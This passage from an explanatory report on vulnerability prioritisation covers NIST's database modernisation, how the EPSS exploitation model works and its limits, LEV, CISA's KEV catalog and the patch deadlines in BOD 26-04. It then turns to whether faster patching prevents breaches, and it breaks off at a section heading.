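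NIST is considering larger changes to the database. From August to 13 October 2026, it ran a public consultation with 30 questions. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST thinks periodic scanning, fixed priorities and manual repair are becoming inadequate, and wants the system to work continuously and take more account of context. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), one question is whether current severity scoring systems are sufficient in an environment driven by AI. NIST has also been developing AI agents to add details to the database's entries, and presented them at its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) in September.

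AI agents could fill most of the gaps by scoring every CVE within hours, but the scores might still be inconsistent. When the Office of Inspector General repeated its scoring test with an AI model, it found about as much inconsistency as among its human specialists. The office did not identify the model, and newer ones may do better. Using a single model for every entry could also make ratings more uniform, but a count based on those base scores would not change when attackers began exploiting one of the flaws.

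## EPSS: estimating the likelihood of exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a particular CVE in the next 30 days. The scores change daily, so a count based on them can rise when a flaw becomes more likely to be exploited. FIRST publishes them for free. Empirical Security trains and runs the model, according to its *EPSS V5 Is Here*, which also reports that Anthropic has recommended EPSS to security teams that expect AI to bring them many more vulnerabilities.

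EPSS estimates the probability that at least one attempt to exploit a CVE will be detected within 30 days. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* defines exploitation activity as evidence of an attempt, whether or not it worked. The attempt can happen anywhere, but one of FIRST's data partners has to detect it. If the scores are accurate, about five of every 100 CVEs that score 5% will have a detected attempt in that time.

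### How the model works

The model uses two kinds of data. The first describes each vulnerability, including who makes the affected product, what type of weakness it is, whether exploit code is public, how much people are writing about it and whether it is listed in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. It also includes the individual CVSS metrics, such as attack vector, but not the overall CVSS score.

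The second kind is a dated record of attempted attacks. FIRST's partners collect it from honeypots (decoy machines built to be attacked), network intrusion detectors and security software on individual machines. F5 Labs, for example, supplies records of internet-wide scanning and attempted exploitation. FIRST needs the date of each attempt because attacks come in bursts, and an undated list of exploited flaws does not show which ones attackers are still using.

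FIRST's data team trains the model on 12 months of history and tests it on the following two months. Every day, the finished model uses the latest description of each CVE to produce a new score. Its inputs do not include a record of recent attacks on that CVE.

| Version | Scores from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | 16 variables and a logistic regression, simple enough for a spreadsheet |
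| 2 | 2022 | Over 1,000 variables and XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees |
| 3 | March 2023 | About 1,500 variables and much better accuracy |
| 4 | March 2025 | Attack records from malware and from security software on users' machines |
| 5 | June 2026 | Better calibration and better detection of exploit code |

The developers of EPSS prioritized simplicity in version 1 and accuracy from version 2 onwards. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes how they also worked from the requirements of nearly 200 practitioners and researchers for version 3.

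The current version scores more than 318,000 CVEs. Its calibration is meant to bring the scores closer to the observed frequency of attacks, which matters when they are added together. The model also uses a modified form of Akhoundali and colleagues' measure of how popular each flaw's exploit code is on GitHub. Empirical Security reports that on the same data from May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. That is a 23% improvement in ranking attacked flaws above the others, as measured by the developer, and does not mean 23% fewer attacks on users.

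### Probability and percentile

FIRST publishes a probability and a percentile for each CVE. The probability is the EPSS model's direct output, according to Romanosky and Jacobs in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*. The percentile is the share of all scored CVEs with the same or a lower probability.

EPSS probabilities and percentiles are easy to confuse. Fluid Attacks' *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, a security vendor's guide, gives the example of a flaw in vm2, a tool for running untrusted JavaScript code in isolation. The flaw has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. On 3 November 2026, its EPSS probability was 1.04% and its percentile was 63.79. Someone who saw only "64" might expect an attack, although the estimated chance was about one in 100. A flaw at the 90th percentile has a probability of only about 4%.

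Percentiles also make poor risk indicators. By definition, about a tenth of all CVEs are above the 90th percentile, no matter how active attackers are. If every probability doubled, a company's count of flaws above the 90th percentile would stay the same, while its count of flaws with a probability above 4% would rise.

FIRST does not recommend a single EPSS threshold for everyone. A threshold of 50% leaves out 98.8% of CVEs. For companies moving away from CVSS, FIRST offers rough equivalents based on the amount of work rather than the danger, and Fluid Attacks repeats them. A threshold of 4% selects about as many CVEs as the CVSS rating "critical" does, and 0.8% selects about as many as "high" and "critical" combined.

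### Coverage and efficiency

Coverage and efficiency measure how well a rule picks out the vulnerabilities that attackers go on to exploit. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the rule selects, and efficiency is the share of its selections that are exploited. FIRST calculated both for October 2023, when its partners detected attacks on 3,852 of the 139,473 CVEs that had a CVSS version 3 score from the National Vulnerability Database.

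| Rule | CVEs selected | Of these, exploited | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every CVE | 139,473 | 3,852 | 100% | 2.8% |
| CVSS of 7.0 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The CVSS rule was only slightly more efficient than choosing at random. It did select 731 more exploited flaws than the EPSS rule, but it selected 76,289 more flaws in total. Lowering the EPSS threshold raises coverage and reduces efficiency, so comparing the two systems at equal coverage is fairer. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* does this with newer data. To cover about 75% of exploited flaws, a company would have to fix 50.7% of all CVEs using CVSS, and 6% using EPSS.

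These comparisons favour EPSS in two ways. They count an attack only if the data partners detected it, and EPSS was built to predict what those partners detect. They also include old flaws that attackers have used for years. According to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, 38% of exploitation attempts target vulnerabilities more than ten years old. A security team gains little from correct predictions about these, because it needs help with newly published flaws.

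### Tests on new vulnerabilities

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested EPSS on such flaws. They took each CVE's scores from 30 days after publication, selected the top 5% by CVSS and the top 5% by EPSS, and checked which CVEs CISA added to its catalog in the following 180 days. EPSS uses catalog listings as an input, so a score from after a listing would partly reflect the outcome being predicted. They avoided this by using only earlier scores and excluding CVEs that were already listed.

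| | Published 17 March to December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs in the test | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| CVEs in each top 5% | 1,919 | 758 |
| CVEs that CISA listed later | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, in the EPSS selection | 16 | 3 |
| Of these, in the CVSS selection | 5 | 4 |
| Possible range for CVSS | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |

The CVSS result is a range because so many flaws score exactly 9.8. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 places went to CVEs tied at that score, and Martinuz and Ceravolo filled them in order of publication. EPSS would have outperformed CVSS in 2025 under any tie-break. In early 2026 the result depends on the tie-break, and it is weak evidence either way because there are only 11 listed flaws.

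In 2025, the EPSS and CVSS selections together contained 3,570 CVEs, including 19 of the 40 flaws. Extending the EPSS selection to the top 10%, or 3,837 CVEs, would have caught 20, so adding the CVSS list was not clearly better than extending the EPSS list.

The EPSS selection had an efficiency of 0.83%, compared with 65.2% in FIRST's example. Most of that gap comes from the definition of exploitation, because CISA lists far fewer flaws than FIRST's partners see attackers try to exploit. The test also leaves out the most urgent cases. CISA listed 92 of the 2025 CVEs within 30 days of publication, more than twice the 40 that the test counted. When Martinuz and Ceravolo repeated the test with scores from day 7, EPSS caught 23 of 60 and CVSS caught 14 (possible range 8 to 21).

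Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) compared several scoring systems in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, using 600 CVEs from Microsoft's monthly releases. The systems often disagreed, which can confuse users, though CVSS and EPSS can disagree without either being wrong. The sample provides little evidence about which system predicts attacks better. Akhoundali and colleagues point out that only 13 of the 600 CVEs were in CISA's catalog, so flagging one more of them would change a system's coverage by almost eight percentage points. In a separate analysis of the catalog, Koscinski and colleagues used the highest EPSS score from monthly snapshots before each listing. This prevents the listing from affecting the score, but a security team has to act on today's score without knowing whether it is the peak.

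Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025) combine the three tools in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*. Their rule first selects any flaw that is in CISA's catalog or has an EPSS score of at least 8.8%, then keeps only those with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more. They tested it on 28,377 CVEs, using security vendors' reports of attacks. The rule covered 85.6% of the exploited flaws, was up to 18 times as efficient as CVSS alone, and cut the urgent workload by about 95%. CVSS-based rules covered more of the exploited flaws, between 90% and 100%.

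The test data in this study may overlap with the data behind the rule. CISA uses industry reports as evidence when it lists a flaw, so some flaws may be in the catalog because of these vendors' reports. Shimizu and Hashimoto also took EPSS scores and catalog entries from a single date, when attacks on some of the flaws may already have been public. Their result therefore shows that the rule sorts known cases well, which is easier than predicting new ones.

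The overlap is complete in *KEVGraph* (Omondi, 2026), which plans upgrades for the outside packages that software projects depend on. Omondi collected 924 JavaScript projects with 1,046 known vulnerabilities, five of them in CISA's catalog. The program finds the smallest set of upgrades that fixes every fixable vulnerability, then moves those that fix catalog flaws towards the front. Its plan fixed the first catalog flaw at step 1, while a plan in CVSS order reached one only at step 18. But Omondi used the catalog both to order the upgrades and to grade the result, so the program was almost certain to do better. The two plans also needed nearly the same number of upgrades, 417 compared with 419.

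Omondi's data are more useful as a check on CVSS. Three of the five catalog flaws have CVSS scores below 7.0, so Shimizu and Hashimoto's second step would have dropped them from the urgent list even though attackers were known to have exploited them.

### Adding up probabilities

Because EPSS scores are probabilities, a company can use them to estimate the chance of an attack on at least one of a group of flaws. If the flaws are independent and CVE *i* has probability *pᵢ*, that chance is

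1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*)

If a backlog contains 500 CVEs, each with a 0.2% chance of exploitation in the next month, the probability that at least one is exploited is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming independence. The expected number of exploited CVEs is 500 × 0.002 = 1. So even when every flaw in a backlog looks negligible, it can be more likely than not that attackers will try to exploit at least one of them somewhere within the month.

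The 63% is the chance of an attack on any organisation in the world, not the chance of a breach at this company. Cyentia found that fewer than 5% of exploited vulnerabilities reach more than 10% of organisations, and an attempt also has to get past the company's defences. In a hypothetical case where attackers try each exploited flaw on one company in 100 and one attempt in ten succeeds, the company's chance of a breach through any of the 500 flaws is about 0.1%.

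The independence assumption also matters because flaws in the same product can share an attack tool, so attackers may start using several at once. In the extreme case where attackers use either all 500 or none, the chance of at least one attack is 0.2%, although the expected number of exploited flaws is still one.

For a large backlog, the expected number of exploited CVEs is a better indicator than the chance that at least one will be exploited. If 5,000 CVEs each have a 0.2% probability of exploitation, the chance of at least one is already over 99.99% and would barely rise if every probability doubled, whereas the expected number would rise from 10 to 20. The expected number is the sum of the EPSS probabilities. Each CVE should be counted once, even if 3,000 servers have it, because EPSS estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited at all, not the chance for each server.

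### What the sensors miss

Jonathan Spring, one of the Carnegie Mellon critics of CVSS, was also a member of FIRST's EPSS group. In a 2022 post for CERT/CC, the university's security coordination centre, Spring welcomed the attention to attack data but argued that "exploited in the wild" was a misleading description of what version 2 predicted. As far as Spring could tell, the phrase meant that a network intrusion detector had raised an alert at an organisation sharing data with one of two companies, AlienVault or Fortinet. Such detectors had signatures for only about 10% of CVEs, so they would never record attacks on the other 90%.

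Spring guessed that most of the sensors were in the ordinary offices of midsize, English-speaking businesses in North America. EPSS could work well for similar companies and badly for others. For example, it consistently gave low scores to flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in internet-connected devices.

This objection is especially serious for a company guarding model weights. An attacker who saves an exploit for one valuable target may never trigger a shared sensor, so the model's training data includes few such cases. A flaw like Copy Fail, which attackers use once they have an account on the machine, may not produce network traffic that a detector would recognise.

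FIRST has since widened its sources. Version 4 added malware records and detections on individual machines, which can reveal attacks that network sensors miss. By then, the developers were seeing attacks on about 12,000 CVEs a month. Akhoundali and colleagues still think the data are probably biased towards network attacks. More sensors of the same general kind would not solve the problem of rare, targeted attacks.

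### Does the score rise too late?

An EPSS score is of little use as a warning if it rises only after attacks have begun. The score for Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, rose from 35.5% on 11 December 2021 to 94.4% six days later, when the danger was already obvious. FIRST accepts this and regards Log4Shell as an outlier. According to ReversingLabs, a study of flaws in CISA's catalog concluded that EPSS only occasionally identified them as high-risk before they were listed.

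One case in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data is more favourable to EPSS. CVE-2025-68613 had an EPSS score of 3.5% a week after publication and 63.8% after 30 days. CISA listed it 52 days after that. A company using EPSS could have acted well before the listing, but the listing date does not show when the attacks began, so it is unclear whether the score rose first.

The model does not predict new attacks from recent ones. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the developers tried this, but past attacks were such a strong signal that the model gave very low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack, including those whose attacks the sensors had missed. FIRST also notes that some partners sell their attack data, and scores that moved with each new attack would reveal that data.

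As a result, a flaw can have a low score while attackers are using it. FIRST says that evidence of an attack should always override EPSS, which works best "just below the obvious". A company following this advice first fixes the flaws with known attacks, then uses EPSS to rank the rest. A dashboard that counts only flaws above an EPSS threshold could leave out flaws that attackers are already using, which are some of the most dangerous in the backlog.

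### Private data and local conditions

Spring also objected that only a handful of people could see the model's code and data, and that even members of the EPSS group generally could not see them. FIRST replies that its commercial partners asked it not to share their data. When the security company Orange Cyberdefense tried to reproduce part of the version 3 results, it had to use its own records of exploited vulnerabilities instead.

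Outsiders can still test the scores, because FIRST keeps a daily archive of them. Martinuz and Ceravolo's study used only that archive and other public records. FIRST also compares the scores it published 30 days earlier with the attacks its partners have seen since. These checks can show whether the scores are accurate on average, but not why a particular flaw has a low score, which an engineer deciding whether to interrupt a training run would want to know.

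Spring also worried that the scores relied on donated data and a few people's work, and could disappear at any time. Empirical Security now provides long-term support, which makes this less likely but leaves the system heavily dependent on one company.

EPSS does not consider whether a company has the affected software, whether attackers can reach it, or what they would gain, a limitation on which FIRST and its critics mostly agree. FIRST advises users to check all three factors, and its documentation warns against treating EPSS as a complete picture of risk. EPSS also scores only flaws with a public CVE number, which excludes most flaws in a developer's in-house code.

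Spring advised each company to test EPSS on its own network before relying on it. An AI developer could list the flaws that attackers have tried to exploit on its network in the past year and look up the score each had the day before the attempt. If most scores were below the company's threshold, either the threshold is too high or the public sensors detect a different kind of attacker.

### Has somebody already exploited it?

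In 2025, Spring, by then at CISA, helped to develop a measure that starts from EPSS but looks backwards. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper that NIST published, propose combining a CVE's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that somebody has already observed an attack on it. They call the result LEV:

LEV ≥ 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢwᵢ*)

The formula divides the CVE's history into 30-day windows. *pᵢ* is the EPSS score on the first day of window *i*, and *wᵢ* is 1 for a full window or, for the latest window, the fraction of its 30 days that has passed. Each factor is the chance of no attack in that window, so the product is the chance of no attack in any window.

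Mell and Spring's example is a WordPress plugin flaw published in May 2023. Over 20 windows, the flaw's EPSS score never exceeded 16% and was usually near 5%. Multiplying together each window's probability of no observed attack gives a 30% chance that nobody had observed one in any window, so LEV is 70%. A company that looked only at the current score, 8%, would have thought the flaw fairly safe.

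The formula uses "≥" because Mell and Spring argue that EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited, which would make the true probability at least as high as the formula gives. They say the model does not take past attacks into account, though it does receive some information about them, since a CISA listing is an input.

That conclusion is doubtful. FIRST says EPSS assumes that nobody knows whether there have been recent attacks, so a score averages over flaws that attackers use and similar ones they ignore. Suppose attackers use half of a group of similar flaws every month and never touch the other half. An accurate model that cannot distinguish the two halves gives every flaw a 50% score each month. After five months, LEV is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, for all of them, although half have never been attacked. The formula can overstate the probability because it treats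 each month as independent, even when the same flaws keep being attacked.

Mell and Spring's own totals are compatible with this. LEV implies that attackers have exploited 1.5% of CVEs published since March 2023 and 14.6% of all CVEs, compared with about 5% in earlier research that the paper cites. Mell and Spring attribute part of the increase to the longer time attackers have had, and warn that older EPSS versions were less accurate. They say the margin of error is unknown, and NIST asked companies with private attack data to help measure it.

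Mell and Spring suggest that a company give each flaw the highest of its current EPSS score, its LEV, and 1 if it is in a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. This keeps a known exploited flaw at the top even when its EPSS score is low. But LEV can only rise with time under a given model, so the number of flaws with a high LEV will tend to grow as the backlog ages, even if attackers have lost interest.

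LEV could also help estimate how many exploited flaws a catalog is missing, though it is poor at identifying which ones. Most CVEs have a very low LEV, but there are so many that attackers will have exploited a fair number of them. Even a list of every CVE with an LEV above 10% included no more than 60% of the flaws in CISA's catalog, and Mell and Spring conclude that such a list cannot replace a catalog of known exploited flaws.

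## Catalogs of exploited vulnerabilities and patch deadlines

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that attackers have exploited. *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 CISA order that created the catalog, requires each listed flaw to have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the supplier.

Most evidence of exploitation comes from security companies, researchers and other government bodies. CISA accepts a supplier's word that attackers are exploiting its product, but checks press reports and other companies' announcements against their original sources. If its analysts still have doubts, they leave the flaw out of the catalog until better evidence appears. CISA says it updates the catalog within 24 hours of learning of exploitation.

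A listing in CISA's catalog shows that someone has exploited the flaw, but not that attacks are continuing, that attack code is public, or that a particular company is a target. CISA removes an entry only if the patch causes worse problems than the flaw, and restores it once the supplier has fixed the patch. A flaw that attackers last used in 2021 therefore stays on the list with newly exploited ones. CISA keeps old flaws listed because attackers can return to them wherever someone still runs the vulnerable product.

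### A faster-growing list

The catalog had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, after 245 additions that year, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts another 324 additions between 1 January and 27 November 2026, which brings the total to about 1,808. There were 224 additions in the same period of 2025. The monthly counts in 0dayNews' *CISA KEV additions by month* add up to 282 by the end of October 2026, so the figure of 217 that Chris Goettl gave Krebs on Security in November was out of date.

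Most of the growth came after July. CISA added 172 flaws to its catalog from January to July, up from 152 in the same period a year earlier, and 152 from August to 27 November, up from 72. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit, found that catalog additions had risen 37% in a year while published CVEs had risen 105% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

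It is unclear how much of the autumn's increase reflects more attacks. In June, CISA committed to listing flaws as fast as it identifies them, and faster processing would also raise the count. Whatever the cause, Little's law implies that if twice as many listings affect a company's machines and repairs take as long as before, its backlog of listed flaws doubles.

### Three federal directives

CISA can issue binding operational directives (BODs), which federal civilian agencies must follow. BOD 19-02, issued in April 2019, set patch deadlines by CVSS severity for critical and high flaws that CISA's scanning service found on internet-facing systems. It set no deadline for flaws rated medium, even if attackers were exploiting them.

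BOD 22-01 added the catalog in November 2021 and covered internal machines too. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number was assigned before 2021. CISA argued that attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of CVEs, and that some of the most damaging attacks combined several lower-rated flaws. By CISA's figures, attackers used half of the exploited flaws within two days of disclosure, so a two-week deadline could limit the damage but would often come too late to prevent the first attacks. The deadline was also the same for a public web server and an office computer.

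BOD 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, revoked both. CISA (2026) says agencies must fix high-risk flaws quickly but can defer less dangerous ones, and warns that AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. The deadline for each instance now depends on four questions:

- Is the machine publicly exposed, meaning that strangers can reach it over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
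- Can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to exploiting the flaw?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control?

The directive's text, which Red Sky Alliance reproduces, counts a flaw as giving total control if it reliably reveals login credentials. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* also includes flaws that disclose all the information on a system. A flaw that let outsiders copy everything on an inference server could therefore count as giving total control, although its CVSS version 3.1 score would be only 7.5.

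The four questions have sixteen possible combinations of answers:

| | Exposed, in catalog | Exposed, not in catalog | Internal, in catalog | Internal, not in catalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatable, total control | 3 days and compromise check | 3 days | 3 days and compromise check | 60 days |
| Automatable, partial control | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not automatable, total control | 3 days and compromise check | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade |
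| Not automatable, partial control | 14 days | 60 days | 14 days | Next upgrade |

"Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be years away. The other deadlines are in calendar days, counted from when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency records it on a machine, whichever comes first. Detecting a listed flaw late therefore doesn't extend the deadline. If a scanner finds the flaw ten days after the listing, a three-day deadline has already passed by a week.

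Deadlines also change when a server's exposure or a flaw's listing status changes. If an agency disconnects a server from the internet, the deadline for an unlisted flaw that is automatable and gives total control goes from 3 days to 60. If CISA then lists the flaw, the deadline drops back to 3 days. Under a literal reading of the directive, those 3 days still run from the first detection, so the agency could be overdue as soon as the flaw is listed. CISA presumably intends to count from the listing.

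### A public portal and an internal server

Equifax is not a federal agency, but its 2017 breach shows how the table applies to a flaw on a public website. The dispute portal was exposed to the internet, and the Struts flaw gave attackers total control. They broke in with ready-made software, so the attack was evidently automatable. The deadline would have been three days even before the flaw was listed in the catalog, and the listing would have added only a check for compromise. Equifax's own rule allowed only 48 hours, but staff missed the portal.

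The Linux flaw Copy Fail gives a different result on an internal server that several research teams share. The server isn't exposed, and the flaw gives an attacker total control. The attacker needs an account first, so suppose the agency classes the attack as not automatable. When the flaw became public on 29 April 2026, the table would have allowed the agency to wait for the next upgrade, although working attack code appeared the same day. Once CISA listed the flaw on 1 May, the deadline would have become 15 May.

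If the answer on automation were yes, the server would have had a 60-day patch deadline before the listing and a 3-day deadline, plus a compromise check, after it. Raters who disagree on that question would set very different deadlines for the same server, much as disagreement over CVSS scores can move a flaw across a threshold.

Real listings have followed a similar pattern. According to ComplianceHub (2026), in August 2026 CISA gave agencies three days to fix a flaw in internet-facing NetScaler gateways and two weeks to fix one in the Linux component libuser that attackers can exploit only if they already have access to the machine.

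None of the four questions is about what data a machine stores, so a spare test server and a server that stores model weights get the same deadline if both are internal and have the same flaw.

### Decisions and scores

The table applies Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method in which people answer a few questions in words and each combination of answers leads directly to an action. The questions can form a decision tree, and organisations with different needs can use different trees. According to Security Magazine, an earlier CISA tree had five questions, including one on the organisation's mission and one on public well-being. BOD 26-04 drops both, which makes the tree easier to automate but leaves out how important the machine is. Jonathan Spring, whose criticisms of CVSS and EPSS appear above, is now a senior technical adviser at CISA and co-wrote its public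 explanation of the directive.

An SSVC result is already a deadline, while a CVSS score needs a second rule to turn it into one. SSVC can also express deadlines that an agency could not reproduce by giving each worrying answer a fixed number of points and setting deadlines by the total. On an internal machine, a flaw whose only worrying feature is its listing has a 14-day deadline, while an unlisted flaw that is automatable and gives total control has 60 days. A listing would therefore have to be worth more points than automation and total control combined. On an exposed machine, the listed flaw still has 14 days but the unlisted one has 3, so a listing would have to be worth fewer points than the other two combined.

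The reversal makes sense because anyone on the internet can launch an automated attack against an exposed server, so waiting for evidence of exploitation is dangerous. Attackers have to get into a network before they can reach its internal servers, so evidence that they are using a flaw is a better reason to interrupt work to patch those.

A decision tree does not rank instances that share a deadline, so it does not help staff choose which to fix first if 300 are due in three days and they can fix only 200. The same problem arises when 300 flaws are tied at a CVSS score of 9.8. The tree also rates each flaw separately. Securin, which sells a competing risk index, describes a flaw in an exposed web server and another in an internal Windows system that would each get a relaxed deadline, although an attacker could combine them to take over the network. In 2021, CISA made much the same argument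 against relying on CVSS.

According to the directive, CISA publishes its answers on automation and control for every CVE, but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found them for only 45.8%. Agencies have to work out the rest themselves or buy them from a company such as VulnCheck, Garrity's employer.

### Checking for an existing compromise

The directive requires a "forensic triage" (a check for signs that attackers have already broken in) when a listed flaw gives an attacker total control and either can be exploited automatically or is on an exposed machine.

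A patch does not remove an attacker who is already inside, as in the gateway break-in that Microsoft described. Someone with total control of a server can create accounts or install a program that restarts after every reboot. Both survive the patch, and a scanner would still report the machine as fixed.

CISA's guidance recommends a schedule for the check, which Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, summarises:

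| Hours after the listing | Recommended step |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Decide whether a check is needed and set up communications that do not depend on possibly compromised systems |
| 2 to 24 | Save evidence that would disappear when the machine is switched off, then install the patch |
| 6 to 24 | Begin to contain the affected systems |
| 24 to 48 | Look for unauthorised access, movement to other systems, hidden ways back in and stolen data |
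| 48 to 72 | Report the findings and decide what to do next |

The order matters because some traces of an attack exist only in a machine's memory. The restart after a kernel patch wipes them, which can destroy the best evidence. Judging staff only on time to patch gives them a reason to skip the check. A company could report the share of machines with a completed check beside the share with a patch.

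The requirement also has a gap, because the directive's deadlines apply to machines on which the agency has detected the flaw. If staff patch an exposed server two days before CISA lists the flaw, the directive appears not to require them to check it for intrusion, even though an attacker may have entered the week before. A check that finds nothing also doesn't prove the server is safe, because a careful attacker removes traces.

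### Who has to comply

BOD 26-04 binds federal civilian agencies but does not apply to national security systems or to certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. The deadlines in the table become mandatory on 7 December 2026, but CISA was already setting short deadlines before then. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on Tuesday 27 October, describes an order covering PHP, the programming language behind many websites.

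The directive binds contractors only if their contracts require compliance. But it covers systems that others operate on an agency's behalf, and agencies must review their contracts and make any changes needed to comply. For cloud services, agencies work through FedRAMP, the federal approval programme, or directly with the provider. An AI developer that runs a service for a civilian agency could have to meet these deadlines for the systems behind that service. Its training clusters would not normally be covered unless the contract included them.

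CISA encourages everyone else to adopt similar rules. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that people will mistake them for a standard that every company should meet. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog at CISA, also doubts that more than a hundred agencies can patch in three days and expects such deadlines to be frequent.

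CISA says few vulnerabilities will be urgent enough to require a fix within three days. At one large agency it studied, 1% fell into that group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. If that agency had 10,000 open instances, staff would have to fix 100 within three days and could leave 6,000 until the next upgrade. These figures come from only one agency, and the urgent share may rise as the catalog grows. But an agency could meet every deadline and still have thousands of open instances, so to measure compliance with these rules it needs to count overdue instances rather than the total backlog.

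### What the catalogs miss

Other organisations keep their own lists of exploited flaws. GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, a page from a European vulnerability database, compared five of them on 27 September 2026:

| Catalog | Entries | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Previdian | 2,804 | Public reports |
| CISA | 1,726 | Suppliers' reports |
| Shadowserver, a non-profit security group | 1,307 | Attacks on decoy machines |
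| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 56 | Reports from national response teams |
| CIRCL, Luxembourg's response team | 25 | Mostly direct observation |

Together the catalogs contained 3,136 different flaws, and CISA's listed 55% of them. A longer catalog is not necessarily better, because for 58% of the flaws the only evidence of exploitation was reports, with no direct observation, and for 10% the strongest evidence was of attempted attacks.

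VulnCheck's private catalog is growing faster than CISA's. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports 495 additions in the first half of the year, compared with CISA's 146. A third of VulnCheck's additions were in website management software, largely WordPress plugins, which matter little to a company that does not use them. Stronger evidence that CISA's catalog is incomplete comes from VulnCheck's decoy machines, where attackers exploited 61 of the 495 flaws. Only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalog. The exploited flaws missing from it included two in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications.

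It is harder to establish how late CISA's listings are. Its catalog collects other people's evidence, so CISA will rarely be the first to report exploitation, and it was first for just 19 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws. In GCVE's data, the median CISA entry appeared 246 days after the CVE was published. That figure includes hundreds of old flaws that CISA added in bulk in the catalog's first months, and attacks on an old flaw may have begun long after its CVE was published. GCVE also examined 2,387 flaws that appear in more than one catalog, and half of them were in all of their catalogs within a day of the first listing. Some catalogs copy each other's dates, so the usual delay may be longer.

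A delay in listing does less harm under BOD 26-04 than under the 2021 rules, because the most dangerous flaws on exposed machines have a three-day deadline whether or not they are listed. The delay matters more on internal machines, where a listing can move the deadline from the next upgrade to 14 days. No patch deadline prevents attacks that begin before disclosure, and VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation on or before the day of CVE publication for 23% of the vulnerabilities it added to its catalog.

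CISA's job is to protect federal agencies, so it also selects flaws that pose a significant risk to the federal government. It leaves out flaws that have no CVE number or no clear remedy, even while attackers are using them. Cisco Talos recommends drawing on several sources of exploitation evidence, especially outside the United States. AI developers have a similar reason to do so because they run software that few agencies use.

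Catalogs depend on reports of attacks, so more catalogs would not reveal quiet, targeted attacks that nobody notices. The sensors behind EPSS also tend to miss such attacks. A company with no open catalog flaws has therefore fixed only the flaws that others have seen attackers use, and only on the machines it knows about.

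## Whether faster patching prevents breaches

In setting its deadlines, CISA assumes that an agency can fix a flaw before attackers reach it. Suppose a fix takes effect on a machine *P* days after the patch comes out, and an attacker arrives with an exploit, a working method of attacking the flaw, *A* days after the patch comes out. Patching prevents the attack only when *P* < *A*. A company that always patches within a fixed number of days therefore avoids attacks that arrive after its deadline, but may not avoid earlier ones.

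The table applies three patching policies to five attacks. It assumes that the company meets its deadline on every machine. Where only the disclosure date is known, it also assumes that the patch came out that day.

| Attack | When it arrived | Instant | 3 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVEit, 2023 | 4 days before the patch | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Langflow, 2026 | 20 hours after disclosure | Prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
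| BeyondTrust, 2026, first group | Within 4 days of disclosure | Prevented | Possibly prevented | Not prevented |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 59 days after the patch | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Equifax, 2017 | 67 days after the patch | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

The Langflow figure comes from Digital Today, which also reports an attack on Marimo, a programming notebook, less than ten hours after disclosure. Companies can rarely patch instantly, because they need time to test patches and a faulty patch can itself do harm.

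Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) describes the BeyondTrust case, which involved remote-access software. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that five more groups were exploiting the flaw within seven days of disclosure. A company that patched on day five would have been too late to stop the first group but might have kept out some of the others.

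These five attacks are not a representative sample, so the table does not show how often each policy works. That depends on how quickly attacks usually arrive.

### An average of minus seven days

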